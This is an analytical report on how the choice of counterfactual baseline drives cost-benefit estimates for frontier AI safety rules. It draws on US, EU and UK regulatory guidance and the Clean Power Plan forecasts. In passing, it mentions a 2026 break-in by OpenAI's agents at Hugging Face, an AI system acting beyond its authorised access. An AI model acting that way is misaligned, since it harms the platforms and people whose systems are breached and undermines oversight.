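# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when evaluating frontier AI safety policies

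## What a baseline is and why it decides the result

A baseline is a projection of what the world would look like without a particular policy. Governments and researchers use it to work out what a policy achieves and what it costs. They take the outcome with the policy, subtract the outcome in the baseline, and call the difference the incremental effect:

*incremental effect = outcome with the policy − outcome in the baseline*

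The outcome can be anything an assessor can count or value, such as serious accidents, deaths or company spending on compliance. Economists apply the method to clean-air standards and trucking rules, and it applies equally to safety policy for the most capable AI systems. The baseline for AI policy is unusually hard to project because the technology, the companies' habits and the surrounding law can all change within months.

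Errors in the baseline matter because they carry over in full to the estimated effect. Let P be the outcome with the policy, N the outcome that would have occurred without it, and B the assessor's baseline. The true effect is P − N, but the assessor reports P − B, which equals (P − N) + (N − B). The second term, N − B, is the baseline error, and the assessor cannot detect it from any amount of data on P.

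Suppose a rule requires AI companies to run a fixed list of safety tests before releasing a model. The companies had six serious incidents last year, and everyone agrees they would have six next year under the rule.

| Baseline for next year | Incidents without the rule | Incidents with the rule | Incremental effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions stay as they are | 6 | 6 | none |
| Models become more capable, testing does not improve | 10 | 6 | 4 fewer |
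| Companies adopt better tests, which the fixed list would crowd out | 3 | 6 | 3 more |

The rule looks useless in the first row, useful in the second and harmful in the third, even though everyone in this dispute agrees on what happens under the rule.

Sometimes the same option is best whichever baseline is used. In 2011 the US Department of Transportation proposed electronic recording devices for certain commercial vehicles and compared three versions of the rule against three baselines, two of which reflected possible outcomes of another rule it was drafting. One version had the highest net benefits under all three baselines, so the department did not need to know which baseline was right to choose among the versions. *Baselines*, a briefing from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, cites this analysis as good practice.

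### Four things that are easy to confuse

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, took effect on 1 January 2026. For someone assessing the law at the end of that year, the situation before the policy is how things stood in 2025. The status quo is how things stand at the time of the assessment, with the law in force. The counterfactual is what would have happened in 2026 if California had never passed the law. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the assessor estimates it, and that estimate is the baseline. For someone assessing a new federal bill at the same time, the status quo, including SB 53, is only the starting point for projecting the baseline.

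The most common mistake is to use the situation before the policy as the baseline. An evaluator who does this credits the policy with every change that followed it, whatever the cause. The Mercatus Center gives the example of an industrial accident that leads other companies to inspect their own plants and fix the problems they find. If a regulator then issues a rule, an evaluator who simply compares the number of accidents before and after will attribute the effect of those repairs to the rule.

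In 2026, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, set off a new push for safety measures. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord had no enforcement mechanism. If Congress had passed an audit law the following month, a before-and-after comparison would have counted any auditing the accord produced as an effect of the law.

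A static baseline holds today's conditions constant over the whole period, while a dynamic baseline projects how they would change without the policy. A static baseline is also a forecast, because it assumes that conditions won't change, and that assumption needs evidence. When the US Department of Labor proposed limits on miners' exposure to coal dust in 2010, it assumed that the number of citations for violations would stay at the previous year's level. The Mercatus Center acknowledges that this may have been realistic but objects that the department cited nothing to support it.

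A baseline that lets conditions change can also be unrealistic. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the Clean Air Act had brought benefits of $6 trillion to $50 trillion. In its baseline, which was America without the 1970 act, six metropolitan areas had dirtier air than Bombay. A Mercatus Center briefing calls this unrealistic because the agency left out improvements that other causes might have brought. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, though the briefing offers no better figure.

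What an assessor has to estimate depends on whether the policy has been adopted yet. Before adoption, the assessor has to project the world both with and without the policy, and an error common to both projections, such as a wrong estimate of how fast models improve, may partly cancel when one is subtracted from the other. After adoption, the assessor can observe the world with the policy and has to estimate only the world without it. The old forecast needs to be revised before it can be used for that estimate. Suppose the invented rule was adopted and the second baseline had forecast ten incidents without it. Models then improved much faster than anyone had predicted, and twelve incidents occurred. Measured against the old forecast, the rule appears to have caused two incidents. An updated baseline that accounts for the faster progress might be eighteen, in which case the rule prevented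 six.

### Frontier developers and the policies aimed at them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One definition of frontier AI, quoted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under this definition, the group changes as models improve, so a model at the frontier when legislators draft a bill may be ordinary by the time the law takes effect. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating these systems, ties the definition to dangerous capabilities instead, but concedes that someone must then judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules cover it.

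Most of these companies publish a frontier safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Anthropic has had one since 2023. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

Public policy has largely built on these documents. Transparency rules require developers to publish their frameworks and report on the risks of new models. Incident reporting rules require them to tell a public authority about serious safety failures by a deadline, which under SB 53 is normally fifteen days. Audit rules have outsiders check a company's models or its compliance with its own framework. Licensing is the strictest approach because developers need permission before they act. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a version that requires approval before a company develops a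 model and again before it deploys the model.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of frontier AI rules, bills and voluntary commitments up to June 2026. It found that all nine include provisions for companies to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. Among the US state bills, those that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. This makes the baseline hard to choose, because the closer a law is to what companies already do, the more its measured effect depends on whether they would have kept doing it without the law.

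### Who has to produce an analysis

The Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* recounts that President Reagan ordered US executive agencies in 1981 to analyse the costs and benefits of their major rules. The present system is based on an order that President Clinton signed in 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, and the Office of Management and Budget oversees it. The requirement applies to large rules, and presidents can change the threshold by order. The threshold was long $100 million a year in economic effects, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*, a 2023 amendment raised it to $200 million.

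Requiring a baseline does not guarantee a good one. The Mercatus Center scored the analyses behind 72 federal rules from 2008 to 2010, and their baselines averaged 2.4 out of 5. Nineteen of the analyses either had no clear baseline or asserted one without evidence.

Legislatures usually have no such duty, and they have written the main American frontier AI laws so far, in California, New York and Illinois, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Legislators often get an estimate of what a law would cost in public money. The California Legislature's staff, for instance, listed what SB 53 might cost the state's labor commissioner and its public university. Such estimates are useful for budgeting, but they don't compare society with and without the law.

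Think tanks, companies and advocates make the wider judgement, and they seldom spell out their baseline. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and that without the bill companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. The two statements are compatible, since companies can drop practices they now follow, but only the second describes a baseline. The law adds little beyond enforceability if the practices would have continued anyway, but it may add a great deal if they would have eroded. By December 2025 Anthropic was using the baseline in which they erode, praising the law for ensuring that commitments could not be "abandoned quietly later". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* likewise observes that much of the law codifies what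 major companies already claim to do, but the law's effect depends on what they would go on to do without it.

Claims about costs need a baseline just as much. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a consultancy's finding that an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would make substantial parts of the state's AI industry close or leave. To attribute those losses to the bill, one has to subtract the companies that would have closed or left anyway. Even simpler cost estimates are uncertain. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* puts the possible burden in the billions of dollars and calls compliance estimates of this sort "notoriously unreliable". Some AI policy analysis does state a baseline. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023),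 which the UK government published, sets out a counterfactual scenario before it describes any regulatory option.

### Could cost-benefit review block a federal rule?

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would create a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Large rules from this regulator would presumably go through cost-benefit review, and some people worry that they would fail it. The costs of an AI safety rule, such as staff time, auditors' fees and delayed products, are fairly easy to price. Its main benefit is a lower chance of a rare catastrophe, which nobody can price well. An unbiased analysis might therefore show a net cost. The White House office that reviews rules could then send the rule back, or a company could persuade a court that the agency had acted arbitrarily.

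Hall (2025), in *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies*, accuses the financial industry of having used demands for quantified analysis for decades to slow, weaken and nullify rules. Hall writes for an advocacy group that wants stricter financial regulation, so this is one side's account. It is a loose precedent for AI, where the International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to add formal assessments of the effect on innovation, which would put more weight on the costs of regulation.

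The record of review supports the worry less than one might expect. The reviewing office has recorded only about 6% of rules as withdrawn and under 1% as returned to the agency. Courts strike down perhaps three in ten of the rules that opponents challenge, but few of those cases seem to be decided on the substance of the economics. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial data-collection rule whose benefits the agency had not quantified, saying that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Judges may have become stricter since, particularly after the Supreme Court told them in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. For now, politics matters more. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes an administration that since January 2025 has told agencies to repeal or trim rules without regard to their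 costs and benefits.

If review did constrain AI rules, its outcome would depend heavily on the baseline. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis suits AI rules poorly. One alternative they consider is break-even analysis, which calculates how much risk a rule must remove to justify its cost. In its simplest form, the required cut in yearly probability is the rule's yearly cost divided by the harm. If a rule costs $200 million a year and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $100 billion, the rule must cut the yearly probability by 0.2 percentage points. With a baseline probability of 2% a year, it needs to remove only a tenth of the risk. With a baseline of 0.1%, it fails the test even if it removes all of the risk.

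Costs depend on the baseline too. Suppose that companies would have spent $150 million of that $200 million anyway, and that the 0.1% already reflects the safety this spending buys. The rule's own cost is then $50 million, and it breaks even if it halves the remaining risk. An opponent can make the same rule fail by charging it for the full $200 million while crediting it only with the extra safety. A supporter can make it look better than it is by counting only the $50 million while crediting it with all the safety, including what companies would have bought anyway. At $50 million the rule might fall below the threshold for full analysis, although an agency can also class a rule as significant on other grounds.

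A rule can also go ahead when the baseline leaves it with no effect. In 2012 the EPA proposed emission standards for new coal plants while estimating the standards' costs and benefits at zero, because it expected nobody to build such plants. Cost-benefit review therefore seems unlikely to stop a frontier AI rule that has political backing, but it would give opponents a way to contest the rule. The dispute would largely be about how dangerous the industry would be, and how well it would behave, without the rule.

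### The parts of a baseline

The first part of a baseline is how capable models would become without the policy, and how soon, because the other parts depend on this. The second is the risk threshold. Many frameworks and laws judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. That comparison can use the tools available in a fixed year or be updated as tools change.

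The third part is voluntary practice, which covers what companies would do for their own reasons and what they do because they expect a law. It can change quickly. The September accord had no dates, but by early December its six signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last part is other law, including state and foreign rules that would bind the same companies anyway and the chance that Congress overrides some of them.

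## What official guidance requires, and the dispute over dynamic baselines

An agency writing a frontier AI rule could project these parts with existing methods, because the US, the EU and the UK all publish instructions for building a baseline. Their officials agree that a baseline is a forecast, so an analyst may not simply assume that today's conditions will last. They disagree about what belongs in the forecast, for example whether to include laws that have not passed yet, or whether to assume that companies obey existing laws.

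### Circular A-4, revised and restored

The main American text is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse their rules. OMB issued it in 2003, published a draft revision in April 2023 and finalised the revision that November. Robinson recounts that the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), also replaced the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal programmes with the 1992 version.

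The reversal changed the instructions on baselines less than one might expect. Hay and Xie (2023) found that the draft revision kept many of the 2003 text's ideas about baselines. In 2003, OMB had already asked agencies for the best assessment of how the world would look without the rule and told them to consider changes in markets and other outside factors. It also accepted that an agency could sometimes forecast a world much like the present one.

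The guidance agencies lost in 2025 was mostly detail. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) explained, for instance, that if a harm is getting worse, the baseline should show it getting worse. This can raise a rule's estimated benefits, because there is more harm to prevent, and its estimated costs, because companies may have to spend more to prevent it. OMB listed technological advances among the changes that deserve particular attention. For long-term conditions, it pointed agencies to expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. This advice suits frontier AI, and agencies working from the 2003 text may still follow it.

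The 2023 revision also covered rules that implement a new statute, which would matter if Congress created a frontier AI regulator. Suppose companies would have ten serious incidents a year with no statute, seven under the statute's own requirements, and five once the regulator added a rule. The estimated reduction is five incidents a year against a baseline without the statute, but only two against a baseline that includes it. OMB generally wanted agencies to use the baseline without the statute for their first rule under it. It accepted the other baseline in rare cases where much of the rule merely restated what the statute already required.

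In 2003 OMB called these the "pre-statute" and "post-statute" baselines. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the final revision renamed them "without-statute" and "with-statute". OMB thought the old prefixes misled people into comparing the world before the statute with the world after it, when both baselines are forecasts of the same future period.

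OMB also warned that an agency has probably used two different baselines if it promises large effects in the text introducing a rule but finds hardly any in the supporting analysis.

### Forecasting in the other guidance

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own, much longer guidelines. In the 2024 edition, the EPA tells its analysts to project population, technology, prices and existing policies, and to describe likely outcomes instead of an outlier. It also says they should not assume a great deal of innovation in one sector and ignore it in others. An analyst assessing an AI rule would break this instruction by projecting rapid gains in model capabilities while leaving safety techniques at today's level, or by doing the reverse.

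A car example in the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025) shows how much the forecast can matter. A rule makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient to cut total carbon dioxide emissions. If people go on driving the same total distance, emissions fall by about 10%. If they would have driven 20% further even without the rule, emissions end up about 8% higher than today (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). The rule still works in this case, since emissions would otherwise have risen by 20%, and it removes slightly more carbon dioxide than it would have if driving had stayed constant. But it misses its target, and a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the rule had raised emissions.

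The UK Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) covers regulation as well as public spending, and the government has withdrawn earlier editions. Analysts must describe "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. They must keep it on the shortlist as a benchmark even when it does nothing to achieve the government's objectives.

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the quality of the government's impact assessments, says a baseline in which "current arrangements continue" should still include changes that would happen without the policy. Its *Counterfactuals* (2020), a guide built around past cases, distinguishes doing nothing from the status quo. If shipbuilding is already in decline, the baseline for a rule on shipbuilders should assume fewer shipbuilders. When the government proposed new police powers against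 the misuse of drones, its analysts had to consider whether airport disruption would have grown as more people bought drones.

### Where the instructions differ

| Source | Laws not yet adopted | Compliance with existing law | More than one baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, 2023 version | Include them if they are reasonably certain to become final first | Consider how far companies comply | Useful in various circumstances |
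| EPA | Keep proposed rules out of the primary baseline | Assume full compliance, then test alternatives if evidence supports them | Only in a few situations |
| European Commission | May include its own proposals | No stated assumption | Can show the effect of related proposals |
| RPC | Include uncertain policies only with a full explanation | Use actual practice | Test alternatives where the baseline is uncertain |

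The European Commission is the most willing to include laws that have not yet been adopted. Its analysts may count a Commission proposal still before the EU's legislators, and if the legislators will clearly change it substantially, the baseline should reflect the changed version. The EPA excludes proposed rules from its primary baseline because they may change or never become final, but allows them in an alternative baseline. Excluding proposed rules can miss changes they cause, because a company may hire staff to prepare for a rule that never becomes final.

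The EPA's caution seems the better default for American AI policy because most bills in Congress never become law. An analyst who included one of the draft federal AI bills in the baseline for a new state law would credit a regulator that may never exist with much of what the state law might achieve.

The European Commission lets its analysts assume in the baseline that an expiring law will continue if an evaluation has found it effective. It usually also wants them to add an option in which the EU repeals the law, so that readers can see what the law is worth. If the evaluation found the law ineffective, analysts can assume in the baseline that it will lapse, unless politicians have clearly committed to continuing it.

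Officials also disagree about whether to assume that companies obey existing law. The EPA normally assumes full compliance, even where it knows that some companies break the rules, mainly to avoid double counting. Suppose one rule requires factories to cut emissions from 100 tonnes to 80, but they only get to 90. A second rule then requires 60. Analysts counted a cut of 20 tonnes for the first rule. If they start from the actual 90 for the second rule and assume full compliance this time, they count another 30. The total is 50 tonnes, even though going from 100 to 60 is a cut of only 40.

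The RPC's baseline is what businesses actually do, whether that is more or less than the law requires. In one case, the government proposed to shorten the minimum period for consulting workers about collective redundancies. The original baseline assumed that every employer consulted for only the minimum period. Many had in fact been consulting for longer, and the RPC expected them to continue, so the shorter minimum would have changed less than the assessment implied. On costs, though, the RPC's position is close to the EPA's. A department may not count the money businesses must spend to comply with an existing rule as a cost of a new one.

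Full compliance would be a poor assumption for some of the most important AI rules. Suppose a law already requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and a new rule would send in auditors to check that they do. If the baseline assumes full compliance, the analysis will count the costs of the audits but no benefits from catching violations. The EPA recommends a baseline of current practice for rules meant to fix non-compliance. It notes that the US banned lead in petrol partly because drivers were putting leaded fuel into cars that required unleaded.

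Current practice is hard to measure in a newly regulated industry. The EPA advises expecting roughly the same compliance that similar companies have shown with similar rules. For a 2008 rule on renovations involving lead paint, it assumed 75% compliance, based on the construction industry's record with workplace health and safety rules. It is not obvious which industry's record would be a suitable guide for frontier developers.

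### Two British corrections

The Energy Company Obligation makes large British energy suppliers pay for insulation and other efficiency improvements in people's homes. The government proposed an amendment that would add a quality mark and technical standards for this work. The department estimated the amendment's cost to businesses by subtracting its October 2018 forecast of the scheme's cost without the amendment from the cost of the amended scheme. But the improvements had since turned out cheaper than forecast, and suppliers had carried over some earlier work. These savings were unrelated to the amendment, but they offset almost all of its cost, so the estimate came to £0.9 million a year. After the RPC objected, the department used the latest prices in the baseline, and the estimate rose to £56.0 million.

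The department first reported that the amended scheme would cost £0.9 million a year more than the 2018 forecast. The corrected figure, measured against an updated estimate without the amendment, was £56.0 million a year. The difference between these figures implies that the 2018 forecast was about £55 million a year too high, provided nothing else changed between the two versions. The department's final figure fell to £17.1 million because the policy changed, not because the baseline was corrected again.

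This kind of mistake is easy to make with AI. If safety testing has become cheaper since an AI law's original cost estimate, an analyst who measures an amendment against that estimate will wrongly attribute the saving to the amendment. If testing has become more expensive because models can do more, the analyst will wrongly attribute the added cost to the amendment.

The other case involved an order to bring British aviation law into line with an EU regulation on air operations. In the original baseline, the UK failed to comply while every other EU country did. This would have effectively grounded British aircraft, so the assessment credited the order with saving businesses £9 billion a year. The department later replaced the baseline with one in which the EU regulation did not exist.

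This correction is stranger than the first because it replaced the original baseline with one that was arguably less realistic. If the UK had done nothing, the regulation would still have applied in the rest of the EU. The RPC calls the replacement a "constructed" counterfactual, meaning one the analyst knows differs from what would really happen. The RPC wanted one here because failing to comply with EU law is so costly that almost any EU requirement would look worthwhile against the realistic baseline, even if the requirement itself did no good.

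The RPC applied the same reasoning to new regulations on ships' ballast water, which can carry invasive species. The maritime agency had put the regulations' cost at zero, arguing that shipowners would have to obey an international convention anyway. The RPC asked for the cost of the convention's requirements, which came to an initial £7.4 million a year.

The RPC wanted a more accurate baseline for the energy scheme, but for the aviation order it wanted a less accurate one that addressed a more useful question. It has also let a department leave out a baseline showing what would have happened without new action, because the comparison would not have been useful. Restrictions on night flights at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted were due to expire in October 2014, which would have left no restrictions at all. Nobody thought the government would allow this, and the real choice was between different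 sets of restrictions, so the department compared its proposal with a continuation of the old ones. An analyst therefore needs to know what decision the analysis is for before choosing the baseline.

### One baseline or several

Whittington, an economist, sent OMB comments on the baseline section of its draft in June 2023 and found that the final version had changed little. Whittington objected partly to OMB's term, "analytic baseline", and prefers "dynamic baseline", because "analytic" suggests a technical answer that nobody disputes and does not make clear that analysts have to forecast. OMB replied that conditions sometimes stay as they are. Whittington rightly answers that this too is a forecast, but the choice of term matters little, since OMB's definition already mentioned expected changes.

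An analyst might need several baselines for two different reasons. A baseline can be uncertain, because nobody knows how the future will turn out. It can also be contested, because groups disagree about the science or about who has a right to what, or have different ideological or religious expectations of the future. If two analysts of an AI rule agree on what drives progress but don't know how fast it will be, they can work with a range of speeds. But if one believes that competition will make companies drop their safety tests, and the other believes that fear of a scandal will make companies keep them, averaging their views would produce a baseline that neither believes. Whittington suggests including each group's own baseline in such cases, so that all of them can regard the analysis as legitimate. This leaves open how implausible a group's view must be before an analyst may ignore it.

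Whittington also wants agencies to use the same basic assumptions. OMB already gives agencies common guidance on the discount rate, which converts future costs and benefits into present values, and Whittington thinks it should do the same for population, economic growth, technological innovation and climate change. Otherwise the health department and the EPA could assume different rises in temperature. The EU already does some of this. The European Commission maintains a reference scenario for energy, transport and climate policy, publishes a yearly outlook for agriculture, and wants proposals in the same package to use the same baseline.

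A shared forecast of AI capabilities would be valuable for the same reason. Two agencies could then disagree about a policy without also disagreeing about how capable models will be in two years. But if the forecast were wrong, every analysis would be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the error. A single official forecast would also be hard to reconcile with Whittington's wish to give each side its own baseline. Publishing a small set of shared scenarios would meet both aims reasonably well.

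The last argument for using several baselines is that an analyst can bias the result by picking a single baseline that makes a rule's benefits look large or small. Whittington thinks using several should be standard practice, because readers can then see how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

The EPA takes nearly the opposite position. It says that one well-defined baseline is enough in most cases and warns analysts not to add more lightly, as an earlier edition (EPA 2017) also did. More baselines mean more modelling and more chances for someone to compare the benefits from one baseline with the costs from another. With three baselines, there are nine ways to pair a benefit estimate with a cost estimate, and only the three that use the same baseline for both are valid. The EPA also points out that three uncertain inputs with two possible values each already give eight estimates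 of net benefits, so it usually prefers to keep one main case and vary its key assumptions.

Mismatched comparisons are a real danger, but an agency can prevent most of them with clear presentation, such as a single table that lists each baseline's costs and benefits in its own row. The bias argument also has a weakness, because a biased analyst can choose a biased set of baselines. If all three baselines assume that companies will abandon safety testing, readers will see a range of results and may not notice the shared assumption. Using several baselines probably helps most when people who disagree with the analyst have a say in choosing them.

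The EPA calls for more than one baseline when there is no single reasonable description of the world without a rule, an exception that covers much of AI policy. It did this in 2019, when it repealed a 2015 rule that defined which waters federal law protects. The repeal's effects depended heavily on whether states would keep regulating their waters at the 2015 standard. The agency could not tell, so it analysed several possibilities. Whether AI companies would keep up their safety practices without a law is at least as hard to predict. The EPA's warning is therefore a reason to limit the number of baselines for frontier AI, but not to a single one.

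### When the technology changes during the analysis

The European Commission warns its officials that modelling alone may take up to several months. If an analyst had started work on an audit law in August 2026, a month before the White House accord, and used a baseline in which no company hired outside auditors, that baseline could easily have been out of date by December.

Some of the official instructions work badly under these conditions. The RPC usually has departments estimate how many businesses already do what a rule requires and hold that level constant over the appraisal period, conventionally ten years, unless they have strong evidence of a significant change. It separately counts action that companies take only under threat of regulation as a cost of regulation. Constant practice may be a sensible assumption for employers who make deductions from tips, although even there the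 RPC asked for more discussion of how habits were changing. The assumption is hard to defend for frontier AI, because ChatGPT came out only in 2022 and a ten-year appraisal would cover a longer period than such products have existed. Analysts should need as much evidence to assume that company practice will stay the same as to assume that it will change.

Reusing earlier estimates is also risky. In 2023 OMB told agencies revising or reversing a very recent rule that they could probably reuse the baseline from the earlier rule's analysis, though it encouraged them to update it. This saves work with little loss of accuracy in most industries, but even a very recent analysis of an AI rule may predate the models that the revised rule would cover. The European Commission sensibly advises checking whether old assumptions still hold before reusing a baseline, but an AI analyst would have to repeat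 that check shortly before publishing.

The EPA warns against assuming a constant rate of technological progress, because even a low rate compounds into implausible results over a long period. It was considering things like the cost of pollution controls. Analysts who applied the warning to AI would tend to assume that progress slows down, which also requires evidence. The instruction to describe likely outcomes and leave out outliers also suits AI poorly, because much of the benefit of an AI safety rule may come from preventing an unlikely disaster, and a capability that looked like an outlier when the analysis began may be ordinary by the time it ends.

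One technique in the guidance holds up better, because it doesn't require a precise forecast. The EPA tells analysts to find switch points, the values at which the recommendation would change, and the UK government asks for the same thing under the name "switching values". Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and prevents a quarter of serious incidents, each of which does $20 million of damage. It breaks even when a quarter of the baseline incidents are worth $50 million, which means ten incidents a year:

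*50 ÷ (0.25 × 20) = 10*

If the analyst expects eight incidents a year without the rule, the rule has a net cost of $10 million a year. If new models come out six months later and the forecast rises to fourteen, the same rule has a net benefit of $20 million a year. An agency that had published only the first result would have given legislators the wrong advice. If it had published the switch point of ten incidents a year, legislators would only have to decide whether they now expected more than that, as long as the rule still prevented a quarter of incidents and its cost had not changed.

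## Projecting technology: from power plants to AI capabilities

An error in a technology forecast can be larger than the whole effect of the policy being assessed. The Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule that required US states to cut carbon dioxide emissions from existing power plants, is a well-documented case. The EPA estimated the plan's effects when it adopted the rule and again when it repealed the rule four years later. The later estimate used newer versions of the same computer model of the power industry.

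### How the Clean Power Plan lost its effect

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Clean Power Plan Final Rule* (2015) projected that power plants would emit 2,227 million short tons of carbon dioxide in 2030 without the plan and about 1,813 million with it. It estimated that the plan would cost $5.1 billion to $8.4 billion that year, depending on how states complied, and yield a net benefit of $25 billion to $45 billion from less climate damage and cleaner air. The cost was also a difference between two forecasts. Under one way of complying, the agency expected electricity to cost $18.0 billion less to generate than in the baseline, while measures to reduce demand would cost $26.3 billion.

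EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Repeal of the Clean Power Plan* (2019) projected emissions of 1,743 million tons in 2030 without the plan. The agency's new baseline was 484 million tons lower than its earlier one, a larger reduction than it had once expected from the plan.

| EPA projection for 2030 | Million short tons of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Made in 2015, without the plan | 2,227 |
| Made in 2015, with the plan | 1,812 to 1,814 |
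| Made in 2019, without the plan | 1,743 |
| Made in 2019, with the plan on its original schedule and no trading between states | 1,681 |
| Made in 2019, with the plan three years late and regional trading | 1,733 |

The agency concluded that repealing the plan would not change emissions and would not save companies any money.

Most of the shift came from the market. Natural gas had become abundant and cheap, wind and solar costs had fallen, old coal plants were closing, and electricity demand was growing slowly. By 2018, emissions from the plants covered by the plan were 30% below 2005 levels, close to the plan's 2030 goal of 32%. The government's annual energy outlooks had repeatedly overestimated the industry's emissions. When forecasts repeatedly err in one direction, the next one probably will too, which is roughly what the EPA argued.

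The plan's design also made its estimated effect fragile, because it set fixed limits. For any one area,

*effect = baseline emissions − limit, or zero if the baseline is already below the limit*

Applied to national totals, this gives a cut of zero with the 2019 baseline. But the EPA found a cut of 62 million tons when it modelled the plan on its original schedule without trading between states. Without the plan, 20 of the 47 states with goals were still expected to miss them, down from 40 in the 2015 analysis, and they could not count the other 27 states' surplus reductions toward their own goals.

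The agency then changed two assumptions that had little to do with technology. It let states trade emission allowances, and it started the plan three years late because the Supreme Court had suspended it in 2016. With regional trading the cut shrank to 10 million tons, and with national trading it disappeared. Both changes were defensible, since states had often traded when earlier rules allowed it and had not been obliged to prepare for the original deadlines. But the finding of no effect therefore rests partly on assumptions about the law. Very roughly, market changes reduced the estimate from 413 million tons to 62 million, and the new legal assumptions reduced it to 10 million or less.

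### What the critics said

NRDC's *EPA's Monkey Business Hides ACE Rule Emissions Increases*, from an environmental group that wanted a stronger plan, objects to the delay, to the treatment of new power plants and above all to the choice of comparison. The EPA replaced the Clean Power Plan with the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which asked coal plants to become slightly more efficient. When the EPA proposed the new rule in 2018, it compared the rule with the Clean Power Plan and found up to 1,630 more premature deaths in 2030. In its final analysis, the EPA compared the rule with no rule at all and found a small emissions reduction of 11 million tons.

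This objection depends on the others, because the switch is harmless if the EPA was right that the plan would have done nothing. If the plan would have cut emissions by 62 million tons, as in the EPA's run without a delay, or by 41 million, as in NRDC's modelling, the replacement raised emissions.

The objection to the delay is probably weaker than the one about new plants. NRDC is right that the model reports only every fifth year, so moving the final deadline from 2030 to 2033 hides the plan's full effect until 2035. But the EPA's run with regional trading shows a cut of only about 10 million tons even in 2035. The plan also required states to stop companies from shifting generation to new plants outside the limits, and the EPA modelled it without any such safeguard. NRDC included one and still found a cut with national trading.

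*What's in a Baseline?*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, defends the lower baseline, arguing that the EPA was right not to credit any rule with reductions that would happen anyway. This is sound, but the paper then counts $6.4 billion a year in lower costs as an advantage of the replacement. If the market would deliver the plan's reductions without regulation, complying with the plan would cost almost nothing, so repealing it would save little. In 2019 the EPA avoided this mistake by setting both the benefits and the costs of repeal at zero.

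The correction greatly changed the estimated costs and savings. American Action Forum's *Understanding Why the EPA's Clean Power Plan Replacement Is Regulatory* describes how the proposed replacement rule's projected savings of nearly $60 billion became a net cost of nearly $1 billion in the final rule. The age of the forecast mattered throughout. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan* (2018), the EPA proposed the repeal in October 2017 and planned to update its model of the industry before finalizing the repeal.

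Lambert, Keyes and colleagues (2020) make a different criticism in *Carbon Standards Re-Examined*. They modelled a tightened plan that halved the 2015 limits and found that it would cut 2030 emissions by 37% against the baseline. NRDC designed the tightened plan, so this evidence is not fully independent, but a lower baseline can still show that a limit is out of date without showing that further regulation would achieve nothing.

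Lambert and colleagues also modelled a less favourable future, with higher electricity demand and more expensive gas and renewables. Emissions under their version of the replacement rule rose by 14%, while emissions under the tightened plan stayed the same. A fixed limit is partly insurance against the baseline being too low, and an analysis with a single baseline leaves out that benefit. Suppose the limit is 1,800 and emissions without it are equally likely to be 1,500 or 2,000. With a single baseline at the average, 1,750, the limit appears to have no effect. But there is a 50% chance that it cuts emissions by 200, so the expected reduction is 100.

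### From a capability measure to expected harm

An AI baseline requires the same kind of projection, but with much less evidence. The EPA could measure emissions in tons and look up the age of every coal plant, whereas AI has no universally accepted unit of capability and its harms are harder to count.

An analyst first has to choose a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. It is broad, but its points have no meaning outside the index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Hours are easier to interpret, but the tasks are mostly software work. Either measure might suit a rule about cyberattacks, but an analyst assessing help with biological weapons would learn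 little from them and would want tests of laboratory knowledge and planning.

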